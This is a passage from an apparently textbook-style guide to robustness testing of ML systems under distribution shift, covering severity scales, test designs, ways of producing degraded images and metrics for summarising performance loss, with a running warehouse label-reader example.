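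The levels of two conditions may not be comparable even when they share a unit. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) discuss a simulated running robot trained without noise. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.10 to its observations cut its score by 84%, while adding such noise to its actions cut the score by 34%. They caution that equal standard deviations need not mean equally strong changes, so this doesn't show that the robot is generally more sensitive to errors in sensing.

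Another option is to measure how far the changed picture is from the original. There are several common measures:

- PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) expresses the pixel-by-pixel error in decibels, and a lower value means a bigger change.
- SSIM (structural similarity) compares local patterns of light and dark.
- LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares how a trained neural network represents the two pictures, and a higher value means a bigger change.

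All of these need the original picture, so they don't work for a photograph that was dark to begin with.

Many benchmarks give only an index from 1 to 5, and their designers chose the steps separately for each condition. Becker and colleagues took 59 degradations from three earlier sources and applied each of them, at all five levels, to 5,000 photographs. They measured the existing levels and deliberately did not replace them with a common scale. These are some of their results for severity 3:

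| Degradation at severity 3 | PSNR (lower = stronger) | LPIPS (higher = stronger) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, robustness benchmark | 26.7 dB | 0.286 |
| Gaussian blur, robustness benchmark | 22.9 dB | 0.402 |
| Gaussian noise, robustness benchmark | 15.8 dB | 0.513 |
| Fog, robustness benchmark | 12.3 dB | 0.311 |
| Gaussian blur, image quality research | 27.4 dB | 0.161 |

Level 3 means a different amount of change for different conditions within one benchmark, and even for two versions of nominally the same blur. Which change is stronger also depends on the measure. Fog is a stronger change than noise by PSNR but a weaker one by LPIPS. The benchmark's version of the blur is stronger than the other version by PSNR and LPIPS but weaker by SSIM.

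The levels in some series aren't in order of severity. When the benchmark changes color saturation, level 3 alters the picture less than level 2 on all three measures. Four of the degradations from image quality research leave the picture unchanged at every level, which looks more like a software fault than a mild degradation. A tester who borrows a series should measure how much each level changes the picture before running the system on it.

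Measured distance is still not a measure of difficulty. A tiny smudge over one digit of a routing code hardly changes the picture but can make the code unreadable. Becker and colleagues therefore use their measurements to describe the pictures, not to predict how much a system's performance will drop. They did find that, at the same nominal level, the benchmark's degradations generally harmed an object detector more than those from image quality research, as expected of a benchmark meant as a stress test.

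### Which conditions to combine

Suppose the tester varies light, belt speed, print quality and camera angle, with five levels each, including the baseline. Each combination of levels is a *cell*. Changing one condition at a time requires the shared baseline cell plus four more cells per condition, or 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 cells. A fully crossed design, which tests every combination, requires 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625. If each cell takes an hour to set up and photograph, the first design takes about two working days and the second takes more than fifteen working weeks.

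The 17 cells give a separate degradation curve for each condition, but every cell has at least three conditions at baseline. In the earlier example, the tester would have seen 98% at baseline, 93% in the dark and 95% on the fast belt, but would have missed the 70% in the dark on the fast belt.

*TestifAI* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for the accuracy to expect if two changes act independently. If accuracy is 90% under one change and 80% under another, it should be 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% under both. As stated, the rule works only for a system that is 100% accurate at baseline. The label reader starts from 98%, so the product is divided by that baseline, giving 0.93 × 0.95 / 0.98, or about 90%. Its actual accuracy under both changes is 20 points lower. This difference is the *interaction*, the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't account for.

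There are compromises between 17 cells and 625. In a *fractional design*, the tester runs a part of the crossed table in which each level of a condition appears equally often with each level of every other. This makes it possible to estimate the average effect of each condition from few cells, provided that interactions are small. If they aren't, the result can be absurd. Take light, belt speed and print quality at two levels each, which makes eight cells, and run these four:

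| Light | Belt | Print | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 lux | slow | good | 98% |
| 50 lux | slow | poor | 93% |
| 400 lux | fast | poor | 95% |
| 50 lux | fast | good | 70% |

The accuracies are those of the earlier example, assuming that print quality has no effect. But the two cells with poor print average 94% and the two with good print average 84%, so poor print seems to *raise* accuracy by 10 points. The difference comes from the interaction between light and speed, which these four cells can't separate from the effect of print. Statisticians call such effects *aliased*. Running the other four cells would remove the error.

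A *pairwise design* comes from software testing, where the aim is to find failures rather than estimate effects. It pairs every level of each condition with every level of every other condition at least once. According to Arif and colleagues, such designs assume that a small number of conditions is enough to trigger most failures. Four conditions at five levels each require 25 cells, which is the minimum because light and speed alone have 25 pairs of levels.

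To build the list, the tester numbers each condition's levels from 0 to 4 and writes down all 25 pairs of light and speed levels. For each pair, the print quality level is light plus speed, and the camera angle level is light plus twice speed. If either result is above 4, the tester subtracts 5 until it is between 0 and 4. For example, light 3 and speed 4 give print quality 2 and camera angle 1.

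When one of these cells fails, the tester often can't tell which conditions caused the failure, because several differ from the baseline at once. It therefore makes sense to run the 17 single-condition cells as well. The two designs share only the baseline, so together they take 41 cells.

If software makes the changes, testing even hundreds of cells may be feasible. The order of the changes then matters, because blurring a noisy picture smooths the noise away, while noise added after blurring remains in full. Becker and colleagues therefore ask testers to state the order.

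TestifAI tests a model with one and two changes, then trains a second model on the results to predict the larger combinations. With three changes at six levels each, including no change, the full table has 216 cells: the baseline, 15 with a single change, 75 with two changes and 125 with all three. On four image tasks and one language task, the tool predicted accuracy averaged over many combinations with an error under 7%, and it ran the tested model 60 to 80% less often. Because the accuracy was averaged, the error for a single cell could still be large.

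*M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) tested every combination to see how much designs with fewer tests miss. It gave four models 1,500 questions about pictures, changing the picture in five ways (such as blur or compression) and the question in five ways (such as typing errors), each at four strengths. This produced 40 single changes and 400 combinations for every question. For two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model, 26 to 29% of the questions that passed all 40 single changes failed in at least one combination. In one case, the model still answered "black" after a slight blur, and also after a few letters in the question were replaced with similar-looking characters, but it answered "brown" when both changes were made.

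The 26 to 29% includes every question that failed in at least one of 400 combinations, but fewer than 0.6% of the individual answers were failures. A user who meets one combination at a time faces the smaller risk, but someone who approves a system because it passed every single-change test should know the larger figure. Random variation explains little of that figure, since about 90% of the failures recurred when Wan and Wang repeated them.

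Because they had stored all the results, they could use them to simulate designs that test fewer combinations, much as the FERET organisers had done with their table of scores. With 25 combinations per question, pairwise designs found 53 to 57% of the vulnerable Qwen questions. Testing the most severe combinations first found 65 to 68%, and testing in an order learned from other models' failures found about 80%. A pairwise design is therefore not always the best way to choose 25 combinations, especially if results from similar systems already exist.

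Of the questions that the Qwen models passed at the 25 most severe combinations, they failed 11 to 14% at a milder one. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that coping with a severe level doesn't guarantee coping with a mild one. The Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, are hundreds of times larger than ResNet-50. But Wan and Wang generated each level separately, so the typing errors may fall on different letters at different levels. The models may have failed at the milder level because of which letters changed rather than because mild errors are harder.

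### How far a claim of robustness can go

Wibowo and colleagues propose a rule for claims about robustness in reinforcement learning, where a system called an agent learns from rewards how to act. They list five things that can change:

- the situation the agent starts in
- what it observes of a given situation
- how the computer carries out its policy, or rule for choosing actions (for example, with coarser rounding)
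- how the world responds to an action
- how rewards depend on what happens

The change can occur between training and use, during use while the agent is still learning, or both. A tester should report which of the five changed, when, how and by how much, and should limit any claim of robustness to the combinations tested.

Wibowo and colleagues cite published results for a simulated robot hand. PIE-G, one of the training methods, lost 24% of its success rate under an easy change of colors and 30% under a hard one. It lost 17% under an easy change of camera view and 81% under a hard one. SGQN, another method, lost 64% under the hard color change and 43% under the hard camera change. The team had to read the starting scores off published graphs, so the percentages are approximate. The hard color and camera changes also aren't equally strong, so the figures don't show that camera changes are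 worse in general. But both methods faced the same changes, and which method lost less depended on the change.

In their experiments, they changed each of the five things in turn while an agent was learning to cross a grid with obstacles. The learning method DQN recovered best when the change was that the obstacles began to move, but this same change harmed another method, PPO, the most. They also classified eleven published studies, chosen as illustrations, and found none that had changed how the agent observes or how the computer carries out its policy.

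Taken literally, the rule would forbid any claim about 75 lux based on tests at 50 and 100. That is too strict if the two results are close and accuracy falls steadily as the light dims. The rule is about right if the results differ by 30 points, as neighbouring levels did in Li and colleagues' experiment, and it is right for anything beyond the last level tested. After the 17-cell test, the maker of the label reader could claim 93% accuracy at 50 lux on a slow belt with good print, but not that the system is "robust to poor light", because nobody has tried it at 50 lux on a fast belt.

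## Producing the conditions: cameras, image processing, simulation and generated images

After choosing the conditions and their levels, the tester needs inputs that show them. For a system that works with images, testers commonly get these inputs in five ways. In the warehouse, the tester could dim the lamps and photograph the labels again, darken stored photographs with software, simulate the conveyor in dim light, ask an image generator for dimly lit labels, or search last year's photographs for dark ones.

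Each method has its own typical confounds and needs its own check for them. Every method also needs a check that the correct answer can still be determined after the change. If a photograph is so dark that it contains no trace of the routing code, no system could read it. The tester may still want to count such cases in a forecast, because the parcel goes astray either way. In a comparison with the baseline, the tester should report these cases separately, or the system will look more fragile than it is.

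### Physical staging

The most direct method is to photograph an object, change one setting and photograph it again with the same camera. The typical confound is drift in the set-up, as when FERET's photographers had to reassemble their lamps for every session. The tester can check for drift by returning to the baseline setting at the end and photographing some of the objects again. If the scores differ from those at the start, something other than the condition has changed.

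Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, photographed pictures on a large screen, which avoided most of the work of photographing thousands of objects at dozens of settings. They put the screen, a camera and two ceiling lamps in a completely dark room and controlled them all from a computer. The screen showed 2,000 pictures from a 200-class subset of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs of animals and objects. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains 202,000 photographs.

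The camera photographed every picture with the lamps on and with the lamps off. In each case it used every combination of three settings: ISO (the sensor's sensitivity to light), shutter speed and aperture (the width of the lens opening). Each setting had three levels for the 1,000 test pictures, giving 27 combinations, and four levels for the other 1,000, giving 64. The camera also took five shots of every picture with automatic exposure, because the automatic values can vary from shot to shot. The computer waited one second after each change of camera setting, seven after switching the lamps and ten after changing the picture.

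Here is the accuracy of four models on the test pictures:

| Model | Original files | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (26 million parameters) | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 (5 million) | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| OpenCLIP-h (632 million) | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
| DINOv2-g (1.1 billion) | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

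Camera settings affected performance so much that the small EfficientNet-B0 with the best setting outperformed OpenCLIP-h with automatic exposure. Camera makers design automatic exposure for human eyes, which may not suit a model. A bright screen in a dark room is also an unusual scene, and the camera's light meter may have misread it. Testers should therefore use the camera and exposure mode that the system will use in deployment, and report both.

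The original files are not a good baseline for these photographs, because every photograph in the dataset has passed through a screen and a second camera. A photograph taken at a good setting is a better one. For ResNet-50, the 6 points between the original files and the best setting give a rough idea of the loss from re-photographing alone. (The true loss may be slightly larger, because Baek and colleagues picked the best setting by its score on the same test pictures.)

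The lamps affected accuracy much less than the camera did. With automatic exposure, switching them off changed accuracy by 2.4 to 4.4 points, though at some fixed manual settings the difference reached 18.2 points. Room light may matter more to these models when they view real objects, because switching off the lamps would darken a real dog far more than a dog on a screen, which produces its own light.

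Re-photographing also leaves out everything that depends on depth or movement. Lamps can't make the dog on the screen cast a shadow on the wall behind it. A wide aperture normally blurs whatever is nearer or farther than the subject, but everything on a screen is at about the same distance. A slow shutter blurs moving things, but nothing on the screen moves. Baek and colleagues acknowledge the problem with light and solid objects, and suggest using real objects or printed photographs instead. Printed labels would work well for the warehouse, since real labels are flat and don't glow, but they would have to travel on a moving belt.

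Three people validated the photographs by comparing all the versions of each picture with the original. They checked that the camera had captured the pictures consistently and in the right position. This check doesn't rule out photographs too dark or too bright to recognise, and some had lost essential details. Human judgment is also an imperfect guide to what a model can recognise. Some photographs from the best settings for the model were so pale that people would struggle to make out the object, while some from the worst settings were easier for people to recognise. Removing every photograph that people find hard to read may also remove some that the model gets right, so it makes sense to report the score with and without the hard-to-read photographs.

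A screen can't be used to change an object's position. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) instructed people to photograph objects with specified backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. In most photo collections, chairs stand upright in dining rooms, so a model can identify a chair by recognising the dining room. Asking people to lay the chair on its side on a bed removes that cue.

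People own different chairs and cameras, which confounds the comparison. A tester can have each person photograph the same chair at both levels, which gives matched pairs, or assign the instructions at random so that differences between homes average out. Someone must also check the pictures against the instructions, because not everyone will follow them. Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Dataset Interfaces*, note that collecting pictures by hand gives strong control over their content but is slow and expensive, and may be impossible for a subject like a polar bear.

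### Image processing

Altering stored pictures with software takes far less work than photographing the scene again under each condition. A program applies a change of a chosen strength to a photograph. The object, its pose and the moment stay the same, so the original and each altered version form a matched pair.

The best-known collection of this kind is *ImageNet-C*, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019. It applies fifteen corruptions to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so one photograph yields 75 altered versions. The usual summary score, mean corruption error, compares a model's errors with those of an older reference network.

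If the program that alters the pictures saves them as JPEGs, it compresses them a second time, and some of the drop in performance may come from that compression. To check, the tester can run the baseline pictures through the same program with the strength of the change set to zero. Any drop at that setting comes from the processing.

A bigger problem is that the program changes pixels without any information about the scene or the camera. Real fog hides distant things more than near ones, but a flat photograph doesn't record distances. The program also leaves out the motion blur and noise that a real camera adds in dim light. If the tester darkens a photograph taken at 400 lux, the label stays sharp, and brightening the image again will recover much of its detail. A photograph taken at 25 lux may never have contained that detail.

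The tester can find out how much this matters by taking a few dozen real photographs at the same light level. If the system reads 90% of the labels darkened by software but only 60% of those photographed in dim light, the software is a poor substitute for dimming the lamps. If the scores are close, the tester can more confidently use software for the thousands of other labels.

Baek and colleagues did something similar on a larger scale. They trained ResNet-50 further with different kinds of altered pictures, then tested each version on ImageNet-C and on their own studio photographs, using the same 200 classes for both:

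| Pictures added in training | Unaltered pictures | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only cropped, resized and flipped ones | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Many kinds of software alteration | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Studio photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Software alterations and studio photographs | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

Training on software alterations added 6 points on ImageNet-C and nothing on the studio photographs. Someone who tested only on ImageNet-C would have thought that the model handled poor pictures better in general. The gain from training on studio photographs may come partly from the model learning what that particular screen looks like, because the training and test photographs were taken in the same room, though they showed different source pictures.

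ResNet-50 is about a decade old, and ImageNet-C scores just above 50% aren't representative of current models. Before using ImageNet-C today, testers should check that it still lowers accuracy enough to distinguish between the systems under test, as the three bears rule requires.

### Simulation

In a simulation, the tester builds the scene in software, and the computer draws what a camera would see. The tester can change the weather or the time of day at will, and can test dangerous situations without risking a real crash. The simulator also stores the position of every object, so it can label each one exactly.

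A simulator's exact labels can include a pedestrian completely hidden by fog, so a system may be marked wrong for missing someone who isn't visible in the image. To check for this, a tester can render the same scene without fog, mark where the pedestrian should be, and have people judge in a sample of the foggy images whether anything is still visible there.

Sun, Segu and colleagues used the CARLA driving simulator to produce *SHIFT*, a dataset of more than 70 hours of driving in eight locations, with 2.5 million labelled frames. They varied cloudiness, rain, fog, the time of day (measured as the height of the sun), and the number of vehicles and pedestrians. These conditions stay constant in 4,250 of the 4,850 sequences and change gradually during the other 600.

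To measure the loss, they trained models only on clear daytime scenes and tested them under other conditions. The table gives results for segmentation, in which a model labels each pixel as road, car and so on, and detection, in which it draws boxes around objects. Both scores run from 0 to 100, but they measure different things, so only the changes within each column are worth comparing.

| Condition | Segmentation | Detection |
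|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime (baseline) | 83.6 | 46.9 |
| Partly cloudy | 79.3 | 47.4 |
| Overcast | 79.4 | 41.1 |
| Foggy | 62.4 | 21.0 |
| Rainy | 54.6 | 41.3 |
| Clear, dawn or dusk | 60.8 | 37.3 |
| Clear, night | 42.8 | 15.4 |

Night did the most harm in both tasks. Among the kinds of weather, rain was worst for segmentation and fog was by far the worst for detection. A few clouds did not harm detection. It is therefore misleading to call one kind of weather more severe than another without naming the task.

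A simulator could repeat a drive exactly in the rain, with every car and pedestrian in the same place, giving perfectly matched pairs. Sun and colleagues instead started their sequences from random states and spread the combinations of conditions evenly over them. With thousands of sequences, the other differences should roughly balance out, but nobody can compare the same pedestrian in dry weather and in rain. Anyone commissioning a simulated test should ask for repeated drives.

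The gradually changing sequences always return to their starting condition, for example from day to night and back to day. Most last 20 seconds and the longest last 33 minutes, so testers can compare fast and slow changes. If a model with fixed parameters scores differently at the same light level when the light is fading than when it is returning, something else has changed, such as the traffic or the street.

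For a model that keeps learning during use, the difference between the two halves can also show how much accuracy the model has lost through learning. Sun and colleagues tested a segmentation model that adjusted itself to every new frame. It got better at night scenes but did not regain its original accuracy when daylight returned. The order of the levels therefore affects the results for such a system, and a tester should state it.

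Simulated pictures can also differ from real ones in unintended ways. Sun and colleagues checked for this using BDD100K, a large collection of real driving recordings labelled by weather and time of day. They trained three detection methods and three segmentation methods on the simulated data and on BDD100K, and found similar rankings and trends in both. They concluded that findings from the simulator carry over to the real world.

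Their results on confidence are less reassuring. They measured the average gap between how confident a segmentation model was and how often it was right. In the simulator, this gap grew from 3.3 points in clear daylight to 64.3 in rain and 64.7 at night. In the real recordings, it went from 9.6 points in clear daylight to 7.7 in rain and 48.6 at night. The gap grew sharply at night in both, but in rain it grew only in the simulator. Perhaps many of the recordings labelled "rainy" show only drizzle, or the simulated rain looks unlike real rain. Two more elaborate ways of measuring confidence showed a much smaller effect of simulated rain, with gaps of 9 to 10 points. Tests in a simulator can thus rank methods correctly and still be badly wrong about how much a particular condition harms performance.

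### Generated images

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, so one can test a classifier on an unusual background by prompting the model for "a photo of a plate in the grass". Vendrow and colleagues tried this with Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model, and a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet, which recognised 2% of the plates.

The classifier failed mainly because the generated plates were almost always empty, while plates in ImageNet usually have food on them. The grass had little to do with it. To correct for this, Vendrow and colleagues used each ImageNet class's training photographs to teach the generator a new "word" for that class. When they used the new word for plates, the classifier recognised 90% of the generated plates without grass and 75% in the grass. When they asked for empty plates, accuracy fell to 6%. They then photographed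 real plates in a small crossed design, with and without food, on a table and in the grass, and confirmed that the missing food was the problem.

The most important precaution is to generate the baseline images as well. A tester who compares generated plates in the grass with real plates on tables will attribute any effects of the generator to the grass. Asking the generator for plain plates would have exposed the problem at once. Generated pictures differ from the originals even with the learned words. In a later test on 100 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 recognised 68% of ordinary generated pictures and 74% of those made with learned words, with no shift added.

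A written prompt either mentions grass or doesn't, so it can't produce a series of levels. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, found a way to adjust the strength. For each combination of a class and a shift, such as huskies in snow, they trained a small add-on to Stable Diffusion. If θ stands for the generator's parameters and θ_snow for the changes that the add-on makes to them, the new parameters are

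θ* = θ + s · θ_snow

where s is the strength. At s = 0 the generator draws an ordinary husky, and as s rises the picture gets snowier.

The generator starts from random noise and removes it step by step, fixing the layout early and the details later. Dünkel and colleagues used the same starting noise for every strength and switched on the add-on only for the last three quarters of the steps. The husky therefore stays in roughly the same place and pose as the snow increases, so the images are close to matched pairs.

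They did this for 100 classes and fourteen shifts. Eight of the shifts are styles, such as cartoon, tattoo and pencil sketch, and the other six are rain, snow, fog, smog, dust and sandstorms. Each shift has five levels plus the baseline. Training the 1,400 add-ons took about 2,000 hours on graphics processors, and generating the pictures took another 350. The final collection has 192,168 pictures, split equally among the levels.

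At high strengths, the object may disappear. The husky might turn into a snowdrift, and "husky" would no longer be the right answer. Dünkel and colleagues therefore built an automatic filter with four tests. Two compare the picture with a written description of the object, and two compare it with the unshifted version. The filter discards any picture that fails at least two tests.

On pictures labelled by hand, the filter caught 88% of those that no longer showed the object and wrongly discarded 12% of the good ones. An earlier method, which used only the written description, caught 90% but wrongly discarded 36%. Wrongly discarded pictures tend to be the difficult ones, so a filter that removes too many makes a classifier look more robust than it is. With no filter, the classifier looks worse than it is. Human reviewers judged that about 1% of the pictures left after filtering still didn't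 show the right object.

Vendrow and colleagues set a stricter standard for the object. Their filter rejects any picture that matches the class description less well than 80% of real ImageNet photographs do, so it would also reject a fifth of those photographs. The pictures that remain probably show mostly typical-looking plates and dogs, though unusual examples may be the ones a classifier gets wrong.

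Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers. These are the accuracies of three of them, averaged over all fourteen shifts:

| Strength of the shift | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 91% | 93% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 90% | 93% | 87% |
| 1.0 | 89% | 92% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 85% | 89% | 86% |
| 2.0 | 80% | 85% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 72% | 79% | 82% |

CLIP was the worst of the three at the baseline and the best at the highest level. Testing only at strength 1.0 would have favoured ConvNeXt-B, while testing only at 2.5 would have favoured CLIP. Part of CLIP's advantage may come from the filter, which uses CLIP to check whether each picture still shows the object and so may remove pictures that CLIP is likely to misclassify. Dünkel and colleagues kept models trained on ImageNet out of the filter to avoid this kind of bias, but they included CLIP among the classifiers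 they tested.

Rankings also changed among models that had no part in the filter. As images were made more like paintings, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other models when the change was slight, but did worse than them when it was strong. Dünkel and colleagues found similar changes in rank when they lowered the contrast of ordinary photographs in seven steps with the ImageNet-C software, so the effect isn't limited to generated images. They counted two models as tied only if the ranges within one standard error of their scores overlapped. This is a lenient standard, so some of the smaller changes in rank may be due to chance.

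They also recorded the lowest strength at which a classifier first got each picture wrong. For snow, these first failures were spread across the strength levels, but for cartoons most came at strength 1.5. This is possibly because classifiers began to answer "comic book", an ImageNet class that is arguably correct for a picture that looks like a page from a comic. Testers should therefore check whether the change has made a new answer correct, as well as whether the old one still holds.

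To check how realistic their generated weather was, Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Zhao and colleagues' photographs of everyday objects and tested it on real and generated bad weather. Its accuracy on the generated pictures stayed at about 95% up to strength 1.5 and fell from strength 2.0 onward, but never dropped as low as on the real photographs. Dünkel and colleagues suspect that the real photographs are harder because those also differ in quality, size and noise. That is plausible, but the generated weather may also be too mild. They acknowledge that the generator has its own biases, so a failure in generated snow isn't always due to the snow.

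*Control+Shift* dispenses with named conditions altogether. An image generator turns a long list of random numbers, called a latent code, into a picture. Friedman and Chowers (2024), in *Control+Shift*, trained classifiers on pictures from one region of codes and tested them on pictures from another that partly overlapped with it. They define the intensity of the shift as

intensity = 1 − (size of the shared region / size of the test region)

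In one series, the training codes fill half of a sphere, and the test codes fill a half rotated from it by some angle. At 45 degrees, a quarter of the test half lies outside the training half, so the intensity is 0.25. At 90 degrees, the intensity is 0.5.

To a person, the pictures looked much the same at every intensity, but accuracy fell steadily as the intensity rose. Training on randomly altered pictures helped, though accuracy still dropped by about 10%. Doubling the number of training pictures from the same region made almost no difference. These experiments are useful for studying how classifiers fail, but they don't help a warehouse manager, who can't measure a latent code the way they could measure light with a light meter.

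### Re-splitting recorded data

A tester can divide existing recordings by condition instead of making new images. The developer trains the system on scenes from one end of the range of a condition, and the tester evaluates it on scenes from the other end. The test scenes are real and already labelled. But someone has to retrain the system for each new split, which a purchaser usually can't do.

*ControlledShifts* (2026) holds back the top 15% of driving scenes on a measured property. Navarro and colleagues used about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's collection of recorded traffic. The models made up to six predictions per scene of where a road user would go next. The error is the distance between the road user's true final position and the closest of the six.

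Navarro and colleagues made three splits in addition to a random one. For the first two, they held back the scenes with the most background traffic (other road users who don't affect the car's decisions) and those with the highest score for safety relevance. For the third, they sorted road layouts into groups and held back the most distinct groups, which turned out to be simple roads such as long, straight corridors. They tested four full models and a crude one that sees only the car's own past movements, without a map or any other traffic. Here is how much the error rose from familiar scenes to the held-back ones:

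| Held-back scenes | Crude model | Four full models |
|---|---|---|
| Random (control) | +1% | −1% to +1% |
| Most background traffic | +12% | +21% to +27% |
| Highest safety relevance | +3% | +8% to +21% |
| Distinct road layouts | −5% | +8% to +37% |

The random split shows that the procedure causes almost no loss. The crude model is a good check for confounds, because its input leaves out most of what the splits are supposed to change. In the split by background traffic, Navarro and colleagues also deleted the background traffic from the held-back scenes, to test whether the models would wrongly change their predictions. The crude model had no input about that traffic, and its error still rose by 12%. The car's own movements must therefore differ between the two sets of scenes, and some of the full models' loss probably has the same cause. Testing the held-back scenes before and after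 the deletion would separate the two effects.

The split by road layout shows the opposite pattern. The crude model did slightly better on the simple roads, so those roads don't seem to be harder in themselves. The full models did worse on them, probably because they were trained on busier layouts.

The small overlap between the test scenes for background traffic and for safety relevance also suggests that the properties are connected. Only 1% of the scenes in either set are in both, whereas two random selections of 15% would overlap by about 8% on the same measure. Scenes with a lot of background traffic therefore have a high safety score less often than chance would predict. Navarro and colleagues instead take the small overlap as evidence that the tests measure different things. Because the properties are connected, holding back scenes with a lot of background traffic also changes how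 many scenes with a high safety score are left for training. To detect such links, a tester can compare the training and test scenes on every recorded property, including those that the split was not meant to change.

### When a named condition is not a shift

All these methods depend on the chosen condition being outside the system's training data, and sometimes it isn't. While putting together WILDS, Koh and colleagues considered time of day as a possible shift for recorded driving images. The model did slightly better on a test set of only non-daytime images than on a validation set that mixed daytime and non-daytime ones. About half of the training images were also non-daytime, so the condition wasn't new to the model.

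In the simulated driving tests, by contrast, night cut the segmentation score almost in half, but those models had trained only on clear daytime scenes. Night was a severe shift for them and hardly a shift at all for the other model. Conversely, *Control+Shift* describes a shift that reduces accuracy even though nobody can see or name it. A tester therefore can't tell from a condition's name whether it is a distribution shift, because that depends on the system's training data.

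Before testing the label reader in dim light, the tester should ask the developer how many training photographs came from each light level. If a third came from night shifts at 50 lux, a flat degradation curve down to 50 lux suggests that the reader will work in the warehouse's dim light, but it isn't evidence that the reader can handle unfamiliar conditions. If the developer can't or won't provide the numbers, as is common with models trained on huge collections from the internet, the tester can still report the drop in performance at 50 lux but can't tell whether that light level was new to the system.

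Combining methods is often useful. A tester can use software to darken images of thousands of labels with little effort and find roughly where accuracy begins to fall, then photograph labels under real lamps at a few light levels around that point.

| Method | Cost | Control | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical staging | High, because of the equipment and the hours of photography | Good, if repeated baseline pictures show no drift | High with real objects, lower with pictures on a screen |
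| Image processing | Very low | Very good, with exact matched pairs | Low where the scene or camera would react to the change |
| Simulation | High to build, low for each extra picture | Very good, including gradual changes and repeated drives | Varies by condition, so it needs comparison with real recordings |
| Generated images | Moderate, with about 2,350 processor hours for fourteen shifts | Fair, because other features may change and the object may disappear | Convincing to look at, but the generator may draw untypical objects |
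| Re-splitting recordings | Low if labels exist, plus the cost of training again | Weak, because other properties can change along with the chosen one | High, because the scenes really happened |

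## Scoring the loss of performance

A full test produces a degradation curve for each condition, but the people who commission tests often want a single number. There are several ways to reduce a curve to a number, and they can rank the same two systems in opposite orders. Here are two invented models, tested at a baseline (level 0) and at five levels of increasing severity:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
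|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 88% | 85% | 78% | 60% | 35% |
| Model B | 84% | 82% | 80% | 77% | 72% | 66% |

A is more accurate up to level 3, and B is far more accurate at levels 4 and 5.

### Six ways to reduce a curve to a number

Let a₀ be the accuracy at the baseline, a₁ to a₅ the accuracy at the other levels, and w₀ to w₅ the share of use at each level. In this example, the six levels make up 70, 15, 8, 4, 2 and 1% of use.

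| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in points at level 5 | a₀ − a₅ | 55 | 18 |
| Relative drop at level 5 | (a₀ − a₅) / a₀ | 61% | 21% |
| Mean over levels 1 to 5 | (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ + a₅) / 5 | 69.2% | 75.4% |
| Worst level | smallest of a₀ to a₅ | 35% | 66% |
| Last level with at least 75% | largest k for which a₀ to a_k are all 75% or more | 3 | 3 |
| Average weighted by use | w₀a₀ + w₁a₁ + … + w₅a₅ | 87.7% | 82.7% |

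The *drop in points* is the number of extra mistakes per hundred inputs. It is useful to a manager who has to plan for those mistakes, for example by hiring clerks to sort misrouted parcels. It doesn't show how well the system performed before the shift.

The *relative drop* is the share of a system's baseline successes that it loses. It helps in comparing tasks with different baselines, but it is misleading when a system can score by guessing. On a task with two possible answers, a fall from 90% to 50% accuracy leaves the system no better than guessing, yet the relative drop is only 44%. Testers can correct for this by first subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies.

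The *mean over levels* summarises the whole tested range, but it depends on which levels the tester picked. If this test had stopped at level 3, A would have led by 83.7% to 79.7%. Adding mild levels would also favour A, and adding severe ones would favour B.

The *worst level* matters to someone who can't control the conditions and can't tolerate a collapse. It too depends on where the tester stopped.

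The *last level that meets a requirement* is useful to someone who can restrict when the system runs, such as the warehouse manager with an alarm on the light meter. The two models tie if the requirement is 75%. At 70%, B lasts one level longer than A, and at 85%, A lasts to level 2 while B fails at the baseline. The requirement should therefore come from the intended use, and the tester should write it down before seeing the results.

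The *average weighted by use* is a forecast of overall accuracy. A leads by 5 points because 97% of use occurs at levels where A is better. B would overtake it only if levels 4 and 5 grew from 3% of use to about 24%, with the other proportions unchanged. But a yearly average can hide a short period of very low accuracy. If the 1% of use at level 5 consists of three or four consecutive days of lamp failure, A will get 65% of the parcels wrong on those days.

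A tester can avoid most of these problems by publishing the whole curve and adding the one measure that fits the decision at hand.

### Mean corruption error

ImageNet-C produces fifteen curves, one for each way of corrupting a photograph, so its designers needed to average over conditions as well as levels. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, work with error rates instead of accuracies. For each corruption c, they add up the model's error rates at the five levels and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

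CE_c = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + R₄ + R₅)

E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates under corruption c, and R₁ to R₅ are AlexNet's. The *mean corruption error* (mCE) is the average of the fifteen ratios, usually multiplied by 100. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

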